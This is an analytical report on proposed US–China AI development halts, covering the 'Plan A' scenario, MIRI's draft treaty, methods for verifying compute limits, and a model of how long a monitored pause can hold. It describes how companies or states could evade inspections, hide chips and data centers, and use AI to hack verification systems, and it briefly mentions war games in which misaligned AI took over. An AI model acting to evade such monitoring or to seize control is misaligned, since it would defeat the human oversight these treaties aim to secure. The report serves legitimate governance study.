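AI 2040: Plan A gives an example of a dispute in 2031. A Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning after its release. The method would be very valuable but would undermine safety tests, which examine a model before anyone uses it. Companies around the world notice the work in the published logs. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain and threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

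The critique objects that the deal contains no procedure for settling such a dispute, and asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Governments sign agreements largely to avoid settling everything by threats, and few would let a rival cripple their economy without knowing what would happen first. The team replied that it had debated how much structure to add and would welcome a better design, but that open research and destructible compute would be an improvement even without one. Any rule that broke a tie between Washington and Beijing would favor one of them, so the gap will be hard to fill.

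A company might evade an audit by persuading visiting officials that a project was harmless safety research when it was training a much more capable system, or by waiting to train the system until they had left. Kokotajlo doesn't trust ordinary auditors, although some of his co-authors thought they would be enough. If the logs were published, rival companies could also examine the work, and they would have a strong interest in exposing a competitor.

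Publication makes it harder to fool the regulators, but they can still make mistakes. According to AI 2040, Plan A is most likely to fail because a regulator approves an AI system that turns out to be dangerous, especially in the first years. Kokotajlo says that someone who fears this above all should prefer a complete shutdown.

The AI Futures Project has tried out its ideas in about 100 war games, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. In ordinary games, the United States and China often agreed to shut AI down, but usually too late. About ten games began with the two countries already interested in something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. In one that failed, the governments restricted compute but couldn't see what companies did with it. Safety research made little progress for years, and then a new American administration removed the limits and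 misaligned AI took over. Kokotajlo recalls this happening roughly twice. The games help find weak points but provide little evidence of how likely a deal is, since the organizers assumed the first agreement.

### Whether open research helps the wrong people

MIRI's draft treaty would make it illegal to publish some of the research that Plan A would require companies to publish. One reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement sided with MIRI on this. Like MIRI, he fears a method so efficient that limits on giant data centers would be useless. Open publication has driven much of AI's progress, including the spread of the transformer. He would allow only people with security clearances to see advanced research, and would station Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones.

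Another commenter answered that secrecy would not save the deal, because if both governments learned of such a method, each could run it without the other detecting it. Kokotajlo added that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. "AI 2040: Plan A" also aims to slow the discovery of better methods. Regulators could ban a line of research that looked dangerous, as they do in the 2031 example, but by then the early results would already be public.

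The disagreement is mostly about where dangerous progress comes from. If it comes mainly from large experiments, publishing the results gives little to people who can't afford to repeat them, and lets many more people check for danger. If it comes from ideas that work on small machines, Plan A would give those ideas to every hidden project. Kokotajlo thinks publishing would give away less because he assumes Chinese spies already have most of the American companies' methods.

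He also describes a more private option. Chinese officials would bring a device running their own AI auditors, connect it to an American data center, and let the auditors inspect everything. The device would report only whether the company had broken the rules, and its owners would then destroy it. American officials would do the same in China. Nobody has built such a device, but it might suit governments that would never agree to publish their research.

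Customers also have reason to worry about their privacy. Kokotajlo says they would keep it, but according to the critique, governments would have physical access to most of what people asked AI to do. Companies could promise to delete customers' data on only a limited share of the world's chips. The team says Plan A would still work if that share were much larger. A larger share would make the plan easier to accept in a democracy, but inspectors would see less.

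### Why either country might refuse

American opponents could say that China would gain from this deal even if its hidden project failed. The United States would give up the chance to reach superintelligence first, and Chinese companies would catch up by reading American research. AI 2040 intends for dozens of companies in several countries to reach the frontier, out of concern that one company or government with far better AI than anyone else's might misuse it. Kokotajlo says the United States would still keep its lead in compute. The deal therefore answers the claim that the United States would fall behind if it halted, but it gives up most of the American lead in models.

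China's gain from the deal would also discourage it from cheating. In the two-country example with the lower risks, if Beijing expects to lose an open race, the race is worth −11 to it, with 8 points lost from coming second and 3 from the risk of catastrophe. The deal is worth 0. A hidden project that succeeds is worth 6, but one that the United States discovers ends the deal and brings back the race. If the project has a 5 percent chance of success, it is worth trying only if the chance of discovery is below about 3 percent. If China gained more from the deal, an even lower chance of discovery would be enough to deter it.

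Accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible, reject the premise that it is dangerous. Alexander replies that even the slow world of Plan A would be richer than the fast one they imagine, with a cure for cancer by 2035 instead of the 2050 they hope for. This is unlikely to persuade them. Those who expect much less from AI than Alexander does have no reason to believe the promise, and those who expect as much but see no danger would want the same benefits by 2030. A better reply to people with low expectations is that the limit on capability would rarely affect AI that never became very powerful, so they would lose little beyond the first pause and the cost of monitoring.

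China's consent is the least secure part of the plan. Kokotajlo thinks China's leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously and believe time is on their side. While this is so, he doesn't expect them to want a deal. He hopes they will change their minds after more accidents, or once they see that America's advantage in compute will keep them behind. According to the critique, this is doubtful because China leads in batteries, electricity, robots and many other industries, and may never feel it needs such an intrusive agreement.

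"AI 2040: Plan A" responds that whichever country is behind has more reason to want a deal, so the United States would become keener if China caught up. But both countries have to want the deal at the same time. Kokotajlo thinks the United States is more likely to refuse, because a country in the lead tends to think things are going well. A shared fear of losing control of AI would solve this problem, as it would for MIRI's treaty. Without that fear, each country might want the deal only when it was behind.

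Since publishing the scenario, Kokotajlo has changed his mind about the order of events. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same, which would show Beijing that the offer was serious. He suggests requiring companies to use 80 percent of their compute to serve customers and only 20 percent for research and training, down from perhaps half now. He guesses this would slow American progress by 25 to 50 percent. He thinks it would also slow China, because Chinese developers copy so much from American ones.

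This proposal is no longer conditional on China, so the claim that the United States would lose its lead applies directly. If China is eight months behind and, contrary to Kokotajlo's view, doesn't slow down at all, it would catch up in 16 months if American progress fell by half, and in 32 months if it fell by a quarter. By most of the authors' estimates, that would be enough time to build the monitoring equipment, but if China still refused by then, the United States would have lost its lead.

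## How inspectors could check that a halt is being kept

MIRI's treaty and Plan A both require each government to confirm that the other has stopped. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys about a hundred ways to do this. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments want an agreement as badly as Americans wanted action after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but that each might still spend billions of dollars on cheating. The checks can be imperfect because the goal is to make cheating much harder, for example by making a banned training run take more than a hundred times as long.

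They rate how feasible each method is and estimate how long it would take to develop. These ratings date from November 2024.

| Method | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | High | Under 1 year |
| Register of chip owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Interviews and whistleblower programs | High | Under 1 year |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
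| Comparing chips' power use with a recorded pattern | High | Under 2 years |
| Chips that help to show their own location | High | 2–4 years |
| Repeating parts of a declared training run | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Secure processors attached to AI chips | Medium | 2–5 years |

Several of the quickest methods need little new technology, but inspectors would have to enter data centers. Methods that reveal less to inspectors mostly need years of work. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful because more access can often make up for missing technology.

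### Finding data centers

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, so a large one needs cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s. In the test behind that figure, software found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. But a government could hide a site, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

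Electricity records can narrow the search for hidden data centers, because data centers draw steady power day and night. But some factories do too, and inspectors would need the utility's cooperation to get them. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates how many American sites inspectors would have to visit at random for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one part of a hidden network.

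If one candidate site in a hundred belongs to the network, inspectors need 299 visits for a 95 percent chance of finding one that does. In the earlier two-country example, a two-thirds chance of detection was about enough to deter cheating at the lower risks, and that would take 110 visits. MIRI's draft treaty allows only twenty inspections of suspected sites in a country each year, which would give an 18 percent chance. To reach two thirds with twenty visits, inspectors would first need enough evidence to narrow the list until about one site in 18 belonged to the network.

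Sales records provide some of that evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. But investigators who know who owns a chip may still not know where it is.

Inspectors have to find smaller hidden sites if a treaty sets a stricter limit on training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals that would ban runs above limits from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A site with 10,000 H100s would reach the lowest limit in a little over a day and the highest in more than three years.

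### Counting chips

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centers. Fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips, while the world has tens of thousands of data centers, most of which have no such chips. Developers are also learning to spread one training run across several sites, so the size of a single building is becoming a poor guide to the size of the training run.

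Each country would declare its chips, and new chips would be registered at the factory. Inspectors would check the serial numbers of a random sample, and cameras and guarded gates would show whether anyone moved the chips. American and Soviet inspectors watched each other's missile factories in a similar way.

This would work well for declared chips and new ones. It would miss undeclared chips sold before the register existed, so inspectors would still have to search for those.

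Officials could practise verification by enforcing export controls on AI chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes two methods as relatively established: inspecting data centers by video, and checking whether a buyer's declared use of its chips fits its line of business. Audits of the computing power that cloud companies provide to customers would be new. The paper recommends developing such methods for exports partly because governments could later use them to check compliance with an AI agreement.

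### Checking what declared chips are doing

A complete shutdown would be the easiest halt to check, but most designs let people keep using existing AI. Inspectors would therefore have to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model to answer users).

Inspectors could read the code. This works today, but it would expose some of an AI company's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart describe several ways to reveal less.

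In one method, the company keeps a record of its training, including copies of the model saved along the way. Inspectors choose a few stretches of the training and repeat them in a data center that both the US and Chinese governments trust. If repeating each stretch from the earlier copy produces the later one, the record is probably accurate. The inspectors need to learn only whether the copies match. The hard part is building a data center both governments would trust.

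Another method relies on measurements such as power use. While inspectors have access to the code, they record the pattern of these measurements as the chips do approved work. After that, they need only the measurements, and they return if the pattern changes. Two papers from 2026 cover parts of this method. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* uses measurements of the electric current that an Nvidia H200 chip drew during training, inference and other work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* uses readings that chips already provide, and includes cases where the operator tried to deceive the researchers. A government with billions of dollars to spend would be a harder opponent than a research team.

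If governments needed checks soon, one of the best options might be to limit the connections between chips. Inspectors would divide a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. One group is enough to run a model that answers written questions, but a large training run needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Inspectors could confirm the arrangement with visits and cameras, without seeing any code. The slow connections would also hamper some permitted uses, such as generating video, and the method would stop working if developers learned to train with much less communication between chips.

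*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting evidence where a data center connects to the outside world. The method wouldn't require a processor that both sides trust, but it would do nothing about undeclared chips.

No method covers every chip all the time, so a chip owner would add up the verified work and show that the unverified computing time was too short for a banned training run. In a year, 10,000 H100s can do about 300 times the work that MIRI's treaty allows in one run, so their owner would have to account for about 99.7 percent of their capacity. With a limit of 10^27 FLOP, the same site couldn't complete a banned run in a year by itself, so inspectors could worry about it much less.

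The distinction between training and inference may not last. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that the two are becoming more alike, and that models can now become more capable by using extra compute while they answer. It finds no comprehensive plan for governing inference.

If a test result would trigger a halt, as in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, inspectors also need to know that the model being tested is the one in use. A protected area of a chip could run the test and produce a digital fingerprint of the tested model, which inspectors would compare with the fingerprint of the model in use. Scher and Thiergart consider this nearly solved in theory but doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a hostile state.

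### Insiders and spies

Some violations leave little trace in a data center, such as a secret plan for a breakout or banned research on a few ordinary computers. Scher and Thiergart propose offering whistleblowers asylum and safe ways to report, and letting inspectors interview AI staff in neutral places. Officials could also track where key staff work, as in MIRI's draft treaty. All of these measures could start within a year, but they depend on people taking serious personal risks, which are probably greater in China than in the United States.

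Verification also depends on luck. Coe and Vaynman note in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that the United States learned of most of Iraq's biological weapons program only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute.

Intelligence agencies can use spies, intercepted messages and hacking to investigate projects that no inspector visits. They can also look for changes in a country's economy or weapons that a much more capable AI might cause. The AI's effects would be harder to notice if its owners used it only for AI research or hacking.

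Intelligence agencies are much worse at establishing that a country has nothing to hide. In 2002 American intelligence concluded that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction, though Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996. Coe and Vaynman write that this conclusion rested almost entirely on presumption, and that the lack of evidence didn't reassure anyone because Iraq was good at hiding things. During an AI halt, Washington and Beijing could easily reason about each other in the same way.

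### Better algorithms and openly released models

All checks based on compute become less useful as developers learn to do more with each chip. Suppose training a dangerous model today takes 10,000 H100s, about the number in the smallest site that satellites reliably find. If the computation needed falls threefold a year, as MIRI's draft treaty assumes, training the same model will take about 3,300 chips next year and 1,100 the year after. It would take about 170 chips after one year if the fall is 60-fold, as MIRI later estimated.

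The work a chip does per watt also grows about 1.6 times a year, according to a figure Scher and Thiergart cite. Combined with the threefold figure, this would cut the power the job needs from 10 megawatts to about 2 after one year and 0.4 after two. A halt on chip-making would prevent the part of this fall that comes from better chips. Only a research ban like the one in MIRI's draft could stop the rest.

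The parties could keep lowering the limit on training, but inspectors would then have more sites to find and more owners to deal with. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. Monitoring declared chips should be less affected, because inspectors check each one regardless of how many chips a violation would require.

Openly released models let people avoid the large training run. Scher and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which developers trained with only four or five times the draft treaty's compute limit. Anyone who has a copy needs only enough chips to run it or train it a little further. The later a halt begins, the more capable the copies already in circulation will be.

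Scher and Thiergart also worry that capable AI could undermine the checks themselves. They compare the most ambitious hacking operations of 2024 to the work of about 1,000 people over several years. With AI as good as human experts, a state might devote the equivalent of 100,000 people to such an operation. AI could also help inspectors, but chips with built-in protections take years to replace.

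### If the United States holds most of the chips

In one of the three possible futures that Scher and Thiergart sketch, China monitors American AI development, whereas people who raise the China objection usually imagine American inspectors searching for Chinese violations. In early 2026, an American company working with the government develops AI that can do almost all the work people do remotely. The United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips, and no other country has stolen the model. China fears that the Americans will use it to reach superintelligence and threatens war if they continue. To avoid war, the two governments agree that American development will move slowly and that China may check that it does. Most of the monitoring takes place in the United States. China might also receive older American models or a share of the economic gains.

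Here Beijing has good reason to fear a breakout by the United States. If the United States holds 80 percent of the world's chips, it has about 16 million by Koopmanschap and Barten's count, and inspectors who missed 1 percent of them would leave 160,000 hidden. The same count attributes 1.12 million chips to China, so missing 1 percent there would leave about 11,000 hidden. To get the same protection as the United States, China would need a much more thorough search of American chips.

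The United States would still have to inspect China, because smuggled chips make China's total number of chips uncertain and because running a stolen American model would take far fewer chips than training it did. But if the United States demanded access to Chinese data centers, it would have to open many more of its own to inspection, including some whose owners also serve the US military. An agreement could therefore fail because the United States refused inspections, even if China was ready to accept them.

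### When proof of compliance exposes secrets

Governments have often refused inspections even when they had nothing forbidden to hide. Coe and Vaynman explain this with a model of two countries, one that could arm secretly and another that wants to check. Inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting country would do better to break the deal and use what it has learned. If no level of openness meets both conditions, the countries can't agree. They could always agree if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, however tempting cheating was, because the inspected country could safely open up until the other was satisfied.

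The earlier two-country example illustrates the second condition. At the lower risks, each country gets −3 from a race and 0 from a joint halt. Suppose American inspectors in Chinese data centers learn secrets that would be worth 4 points to the United States in a race. The United States would then get 1 from racing, so it would rather end the halt. Beijing can foresee this and refuse to let the inspectors in. At the higher risks, where each country gets −15 from a race, the secrets would have to be worth more than 15 points for the United States to prefer racing.

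*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) considers arms control for AI in general unlikely to succeed, but argues that controls on superintelligence could work even without an ideal balance between transparency and security. The more a government fears the race to superintelligence, the more exposure to inspectors it should accept.

In Iraq, inspectors could not check for weapons programs without learning things that could have endangered Saddam Hussein. They needed to see his palaces and the office that had concealed the programs, but the same office protected his life, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could easily see under construction.

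The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles included a way to check compliance while protecting military secrets. The United States had first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but then realized it couldn't accept them itself. It settled for access to one Soviet missile factory, where a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

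Several proposed AI checks follow the same principle. A secure processor could sit beside each AI chip and report only whether the chip had followed the rules. A case around them would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test a version for existing chips in less than two years. Hidden back doors would be a worry here too. A simpler precaution is to keep AI data centers away from military bases and other sensitive computers.

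Neutral inspectors might also help, though Coe and Vaynman note that the CIA penetrated the international inspection teams in Iraq. Until the technology is ready, inspectors would need the kind of access that governments have most often refused. Scher and Thiergart assume that political will would overcome such refusals, but the history suggests it would take a great deal of it.

### How AI differs from missiles and uranium

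*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) points out that nuclear inspectors too have to cover companies as well as governments, protect secrets, and keep count of items with peaceful uses across a whole country. According to the paper, governments would be less willing to accept costly inspection for AI because they gave AI security a lower priority, but this might change as the dangers became more pressing.

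*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian use, and by how widely countries use them for other things. Long-range missiles are easy to recognize and have few other uses, so they are relatively easy to limit. A uranium plant looks much the same whether it makes fuel for power stations or for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. But they learn little there about the rest of the country's forces or economy, which is partly why governments let them in.

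Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to limit military AI to fail because AI is hard to classify as military or civilian and is useful almost everywhere. They suggest that governments agree on how they will behave instead of what they may possess. A halt to large training runs would avoid part of the difficulty, because it would apply whatever the model was for. But inspectors would still have to enter data centers that handle the private business of thousands of customers.

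Like missiles, chips are physical objects that only a few factories can make. But a lost chip is hard to tell from other computer equipment at a distance, and the number of chips needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes much less. Software is even harder to control because people can copy a finished model, unlike a missile. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares military AI with biological weapons, whose 1972 treaty has no inspection system, and says AI would probably be even harder to verify.

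### Whether regulators could act independently

Foreign inspectors can't do everything, so each country's own officials would have to enforce much of a treaty. Chinese regulators answer to ministries and the Communist Party, so it is doubtful that they could act against the government's wishes. In 2020 they stopped a huge share sale by the payments company Ant Group at the last minute, after its founder, Jack Ma, criticized financial regulation and alarmed central leaders.

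Local officials have their own reasons to ignore violations. During China's 2013–2017 campaign against air pollution, some officials in Hebei and Shandong protected local industry by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspectors. A province with a leading AI company might protect it in the same way.

The Communist Party's power would help enforce the treaty if a province or a company cheated against Beijing's wishes. But a Chinese regulator could hardly stop Beijing itself from cheating, so other countries would need direct access. China already accepts international inspectors in parts of its civil nuclear industry, where they work alongside Chinese agencies that also lack political independence.

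American regulators have more support from courts, Congress and the press, but they also answer to politicians. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss. A president who postponed even voluntary reviews of new models could press officials not to enforce a halt. Regulators might also depend too much on the companies they regulate. American aviation officials let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people. AI companies know far more about their models than the government does. In either country, a secret military project might be outside a civilian regulator's authority.

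An American violation would probably be more likely to leak than a Chinese one. Coe and Vaynman expect open societies to be easier to monitor from outside, and they found that this made the United States more eager than the Soviet Union for inspections during the Cold War. Washington would again need inspections more than Beijing would, even if most of the world's chips were in the United States.

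## A model of how long a mutual pause can hold

Detecting a violation helps only if the other government still has time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models this response window and finds that it shrinks during a pause that both countries keep, because they stop improving their AI but continue installing chips. A government that starts cheating in the second year can therefore move faster than one that starts in the first. In the main example, after 18.9 months, no level of monitoring is both good enough to deter cheating and cheap enough for both governments to accept.

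### How a follower catches up

Gan measures AI capability on a scale from 0, where AI can do all of a company's programming, to 1, where it outperforms top human experts at almost any mental task. Without a pause, the leading country would get from 0 to 1 in 18 months. Its progress each month is

φ(*F*) × (*xK*)^ε

and the follower's progress is

*a* × e^(γ*t*) × φ(*B*)/φ(0) + δ × (*F* − *B*)

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
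|---|---|---|
| *F*, *B* | Capability of the leader and of the follower | The follower starts six months behind |
| *K* | The leader's compute | Doubles every six months |
| *x* | Share of that compute used to improve AI | One half at full speed |
| ε | How strongly research speed depends on compute | ½, so four times the compute doubles the speed |
| φ | How productive research is with AI of a given capability | Ten times higher at 1 than at 0 |
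| *a* | Speed of the follower's own research at the start | 13 percent of the leader's, at equal capability |
| γ, *t* | Growth rate of research capacity; months since the start | Capacity doubles every year |
| δ | Share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader | 10.6 percent |

In the second equation, the first term is the follower's own research and the second is diffusion, meaning what the follower learns from the leader. *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, August 2026) describes how Chinese companies learn from American ones by training their models on the output of American models and using methods that Americans discovered.

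Suppose the follower is 100 points behind when the leader halts. In the first month, diffusion closes about 11 points of the gap and the follower's own research closes another two or three. When only 20 points remain, diffusion closes only about two a month, so the follower has to close most of the remaining gap through its own research. This is why a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader.

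The 12 months is an input to the model. The AI Futures Project had guessed that China was four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch a halted United States, and Gan chose *a* and δ to reproduce those guesses. Those values imply that diffusion initially supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress. Nobody has measured this share directly. A simpler calculation that assumes constant speeds puts it at 94 percent with a four-month lead and 58 percent with an eight-month one.

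If diffusion matters this much, security against theft and copying delays the follower more than slower chip growth does. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time to 14.9 months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it only to 13.3 months. Plan A's requirement to publish research would speed diffusion and shorten the catch-up time.

The leader could also slow down without halting. The follower's own research is so slow that the leader could stay ahead by using just 0.86 percent of its compute to improve AI, though it would have almost no time to respond if the follower sped up. The timing of a slowdown also matters. In Gan's simulations, a limit on monthly risk that applied only to the leader raised the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent. The limit slowed the leader mainly near the end, when AI was most dangerous, and let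 the follower catch up.

### Why the response window shrinks

A leader that halts alone has to restart within 12 months or the follower will pass it. If both halt, the gap between them stays the same and they can stay paused for longer. They have good reason to, since the simulated chance of catastrophe falls to 27 percent with a joint pause of 12 months, 7 percent with 24 and 2.3 percent with 36. These figures depend on the optimistic assumption that the first country to reach 1 on the scale also ends the danger from the other country's AI. Without that assumption, a 24-month pause still leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe.

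The follower's research capacity doubles every year during the pause. If it breaks the pause on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. If it waits a year, it needs 8.61 months, and after two years, 5.74 months. A monitoring system that takes ten months to detect a secret project would therefore be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later, even though both countries had kept their promises until then and the visible gap between their models had not changed.

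### What monitoring must achieve and what each side will pay

To find out when this breaks an agreement, Gan assigns each government a value for every outcome. Surviving is worth 1 point and controlling the future is worth 4. The two countries expect to split those 4 points equally unless one of them breaks out successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 points and pausing subtracts 0.2.

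If both countries pause, each gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 points. If both race, each gets 1. If one breaks out and the other doesn't respond, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the lower-risk case in the two-country example at the start of this report.

A cheater that the other side discovers in time ends up in the race and gets 1 point instead of 3.2. Cheating is therefore no better than the 2.5 points for honoring the pause if inspectors have at least a 0.7/2.2, or 32 percent, chance of finding a secret project within the response window. To reach that chance, they can take up to 31 months on average to find a project if the window is 12 months, but only 15 months on average if it is 5.74 months.

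Better monitoring costs more, and neither government will spend more on it than it gains by avoiding the race, which is 1.5 points. If *m* is the number of times a month that inspectors would on average detect an ongoing violation, an agreement needs

ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)] / *w* ≤ *m* ≤ (*C* − *R*)/η

Here *C*, *T* and *R* are the values of a joint pause, a successful breakout and a race. The response window is *w* months, and Gan sets the cost of monitoring, η, at 27. The left side is the least monitoring that deters cheating, and the right side is the most that either government will pay for. With these numbers the left side is 0.383/*w* and the right side is 0.0556.

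| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Value of the agreement after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1 point, so by month 24 both governments would prefer it to a monitored pause. Inspectors could still deter cheating then, but the monitoring would use up 1.8 points and save only 1.5. The two sides of the formula are equal when the window is 6.89 months, at month 18.9.

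### What moves the date

Gan varies the example in several ways.

| Change to the example | Last month in which an agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
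| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| AI would take 36 months to get from 0 to 1 | 19.1 |

At double the cost, an agreement would need a window of 13.8 months, but the window is only 12 months even on the first day. At half the cost, 3.45 months is enough. The pause in the example lasts 36 months, and a breakout begun in month 31.8 or later would not succeed before the pause ended. Under Gan's equations, a longer pause with cheap monitoring would hold until about month 37.

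Matched safety research helps because it makes the joint pause safer and so more valuable. In the simulations, it cuts the risk left after a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying the same cut to the 10 percent in the example raises the value of a joint pause from 2.5 points to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and each government will pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough.

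If a president took two months to confirm a violation, consult allies and order companies back to work, that delay would shorten the agreement by eight months. Keeping research teams and data centers ready to restart would reduce the delay, but the other side might see that as preparation for a breakout.

### Rivals that are closer together

A follower that relies on copying slows down as it approaches the leader, but one with plenty of its own chips doesn't. A country six months behind with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, because it would be repeating the leader's work with more chips than the leader had at the time. That is below the 6.89-month minimum for an agreement to start. Halving the monitoring cost would allow an agreement, but by the same equations it would last only about five months.

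With equal compute, a follower that copied nothing would have to be at least 11.6 months behind for an agreement to start. The minimum lag would fall to 7.3 months if the follower had half the leader's compute and 4.9 months if it had a quarter. The same formula gives about three months for a tenth, which is roughly what China has by one estimate. China's present lag of perhaps four to nine months would then be enough, but it would be too short if China caught up in chips. MIRI's draft treaty and Plan A would both help China catch up in chips, which would make either agreement harder to keep.

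Two countries with equally good AI have no gap to close, so either would be ahead as soon as it cheated. How long an agreement can hold then depends on how big a lead has to be to be decisive. If a decisive lead takes as much progress as the leader would make in its first six months at full speed, no agreement can start. If it takes 12 months' worth, an agreement can hold until month 12.4.

Beijing also needs time to answer an American breakout. Gan fixes that window at 12 months in the main example, but the Americans' chips would be multiplying too. If the window starts at 12 months and shrinks in the same way, the agreement again ends at month 12.4. If the race were uneven, and the leader could expect 55 percent of the control afterward instead of half, the follower would gain less from the pause and the agreement would end at month 10.8.

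### Plan A's five-year pause

Plan A's long pause is meant to last 60 months, more than three times as long as an agreement can hold in the main example. Much of the difference comes from how fast compute grows. At Gan's rate, compute would increase about a thousandfold in five years. According to figures quoted in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique from July 2026, compute in the scenario grows by only 26 to 100 percent a year (0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude) between 2034 and 2040.

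Putting those rates into Gan's equations, with everything else unchanged, gives a much longer agreement.

| Growth of compute per year | Response window at the start (months) | Month in which it falls to 6.89 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 percent (Gan's example) | 12.0 | 19 |
| 100 percent | 13.3 | 42 |
| 58 percent | 13.9 | 65 |
| 26 percent | 14.5 | 134 |
| None | 15.1 | Never |

At the middle of Plan A's range, the pause could just about last 60 months, and at the top it would fail a year and a half early. Other features of Plan A make the comparison less favorable. Its long pause begins at 1 on the capability scale, where research is ten times as productive as at 0, and it lets other countries catch up with American models. Between equals who regard 12 months' progress as decisive, the pause would last about 45 months at the middle rate.

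But Plan A would make cheating harder than it is in Gan's model, where a cheating country can secretly restart its whole research program. Under Plan A, inspectors would watch the declared chips, so a secret project would have only hidden ones. If the follower could use 1 percent of its compute, could not add more, and still learned from the leader at the same rate, it would take about 35 months to catch up. A good register of chips could therefore lengthen the response window more than any of the changes Gan tests.

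The Plan A team worries more about politics than about hidden projects. In a comment on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one member estimated a roughly 10 percent chance that a hidden project would build AI at the level of top experts undetected before 2040, and a roughly 50 percent chance that the deal would collapse or seriously weaken by then.

The race after a collapse could also be faster than Kokotajlo suggests. Forethought calculates that compute in the scenario grows about 10,000-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so one that would have taken a year in 2030 could take less than a day by then. In Gan's model, ten times the compute makes research only about three times faster, so the response windows in the table may be too long.

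### If the deal also stops compute growth

Gan's proof that the window must shrink applies only if the follower's research capacity keeps growing. The paper gives results for faster and slower growth but does not work out a complete freeze. The equations make that case simple. With no new chips, the follower's catch-up time is close to

ln(1 + *u*)/δ

where *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader halts. In the example *u* is about 4, which gives roughly 15 months. Nothing in the formula depends on the date, so the window would be as long in the fifth year as on the first day. Freezing compute would thus remove the deadline in the main example altogether.

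A freeze would do less for near-equals. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need 5.1 months instead of 4.4, which is still too few at the normal monitoring cost. At half that cost, however, a freeze would turn an agreement that lasts five months into one with no deadline.

A freeze on chips would also need limits on research. If people outside the agreement kept finding better methods, a cheater could use them on its old chips. If methods improve threefold a year, as MIRI's draft assumes, and better methods count for as much as extra chips, the deadline would return at about month 25.

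Governments could strengthen the freeze by dismantling chips and chip factories, but MIRI's drafters decided against this. A reader proposed it in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement. Kokotajlo replied that the idea might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would matter more if nobody else had many. The reader expected spies to find such a project and thought most of its chips would break after about five years.

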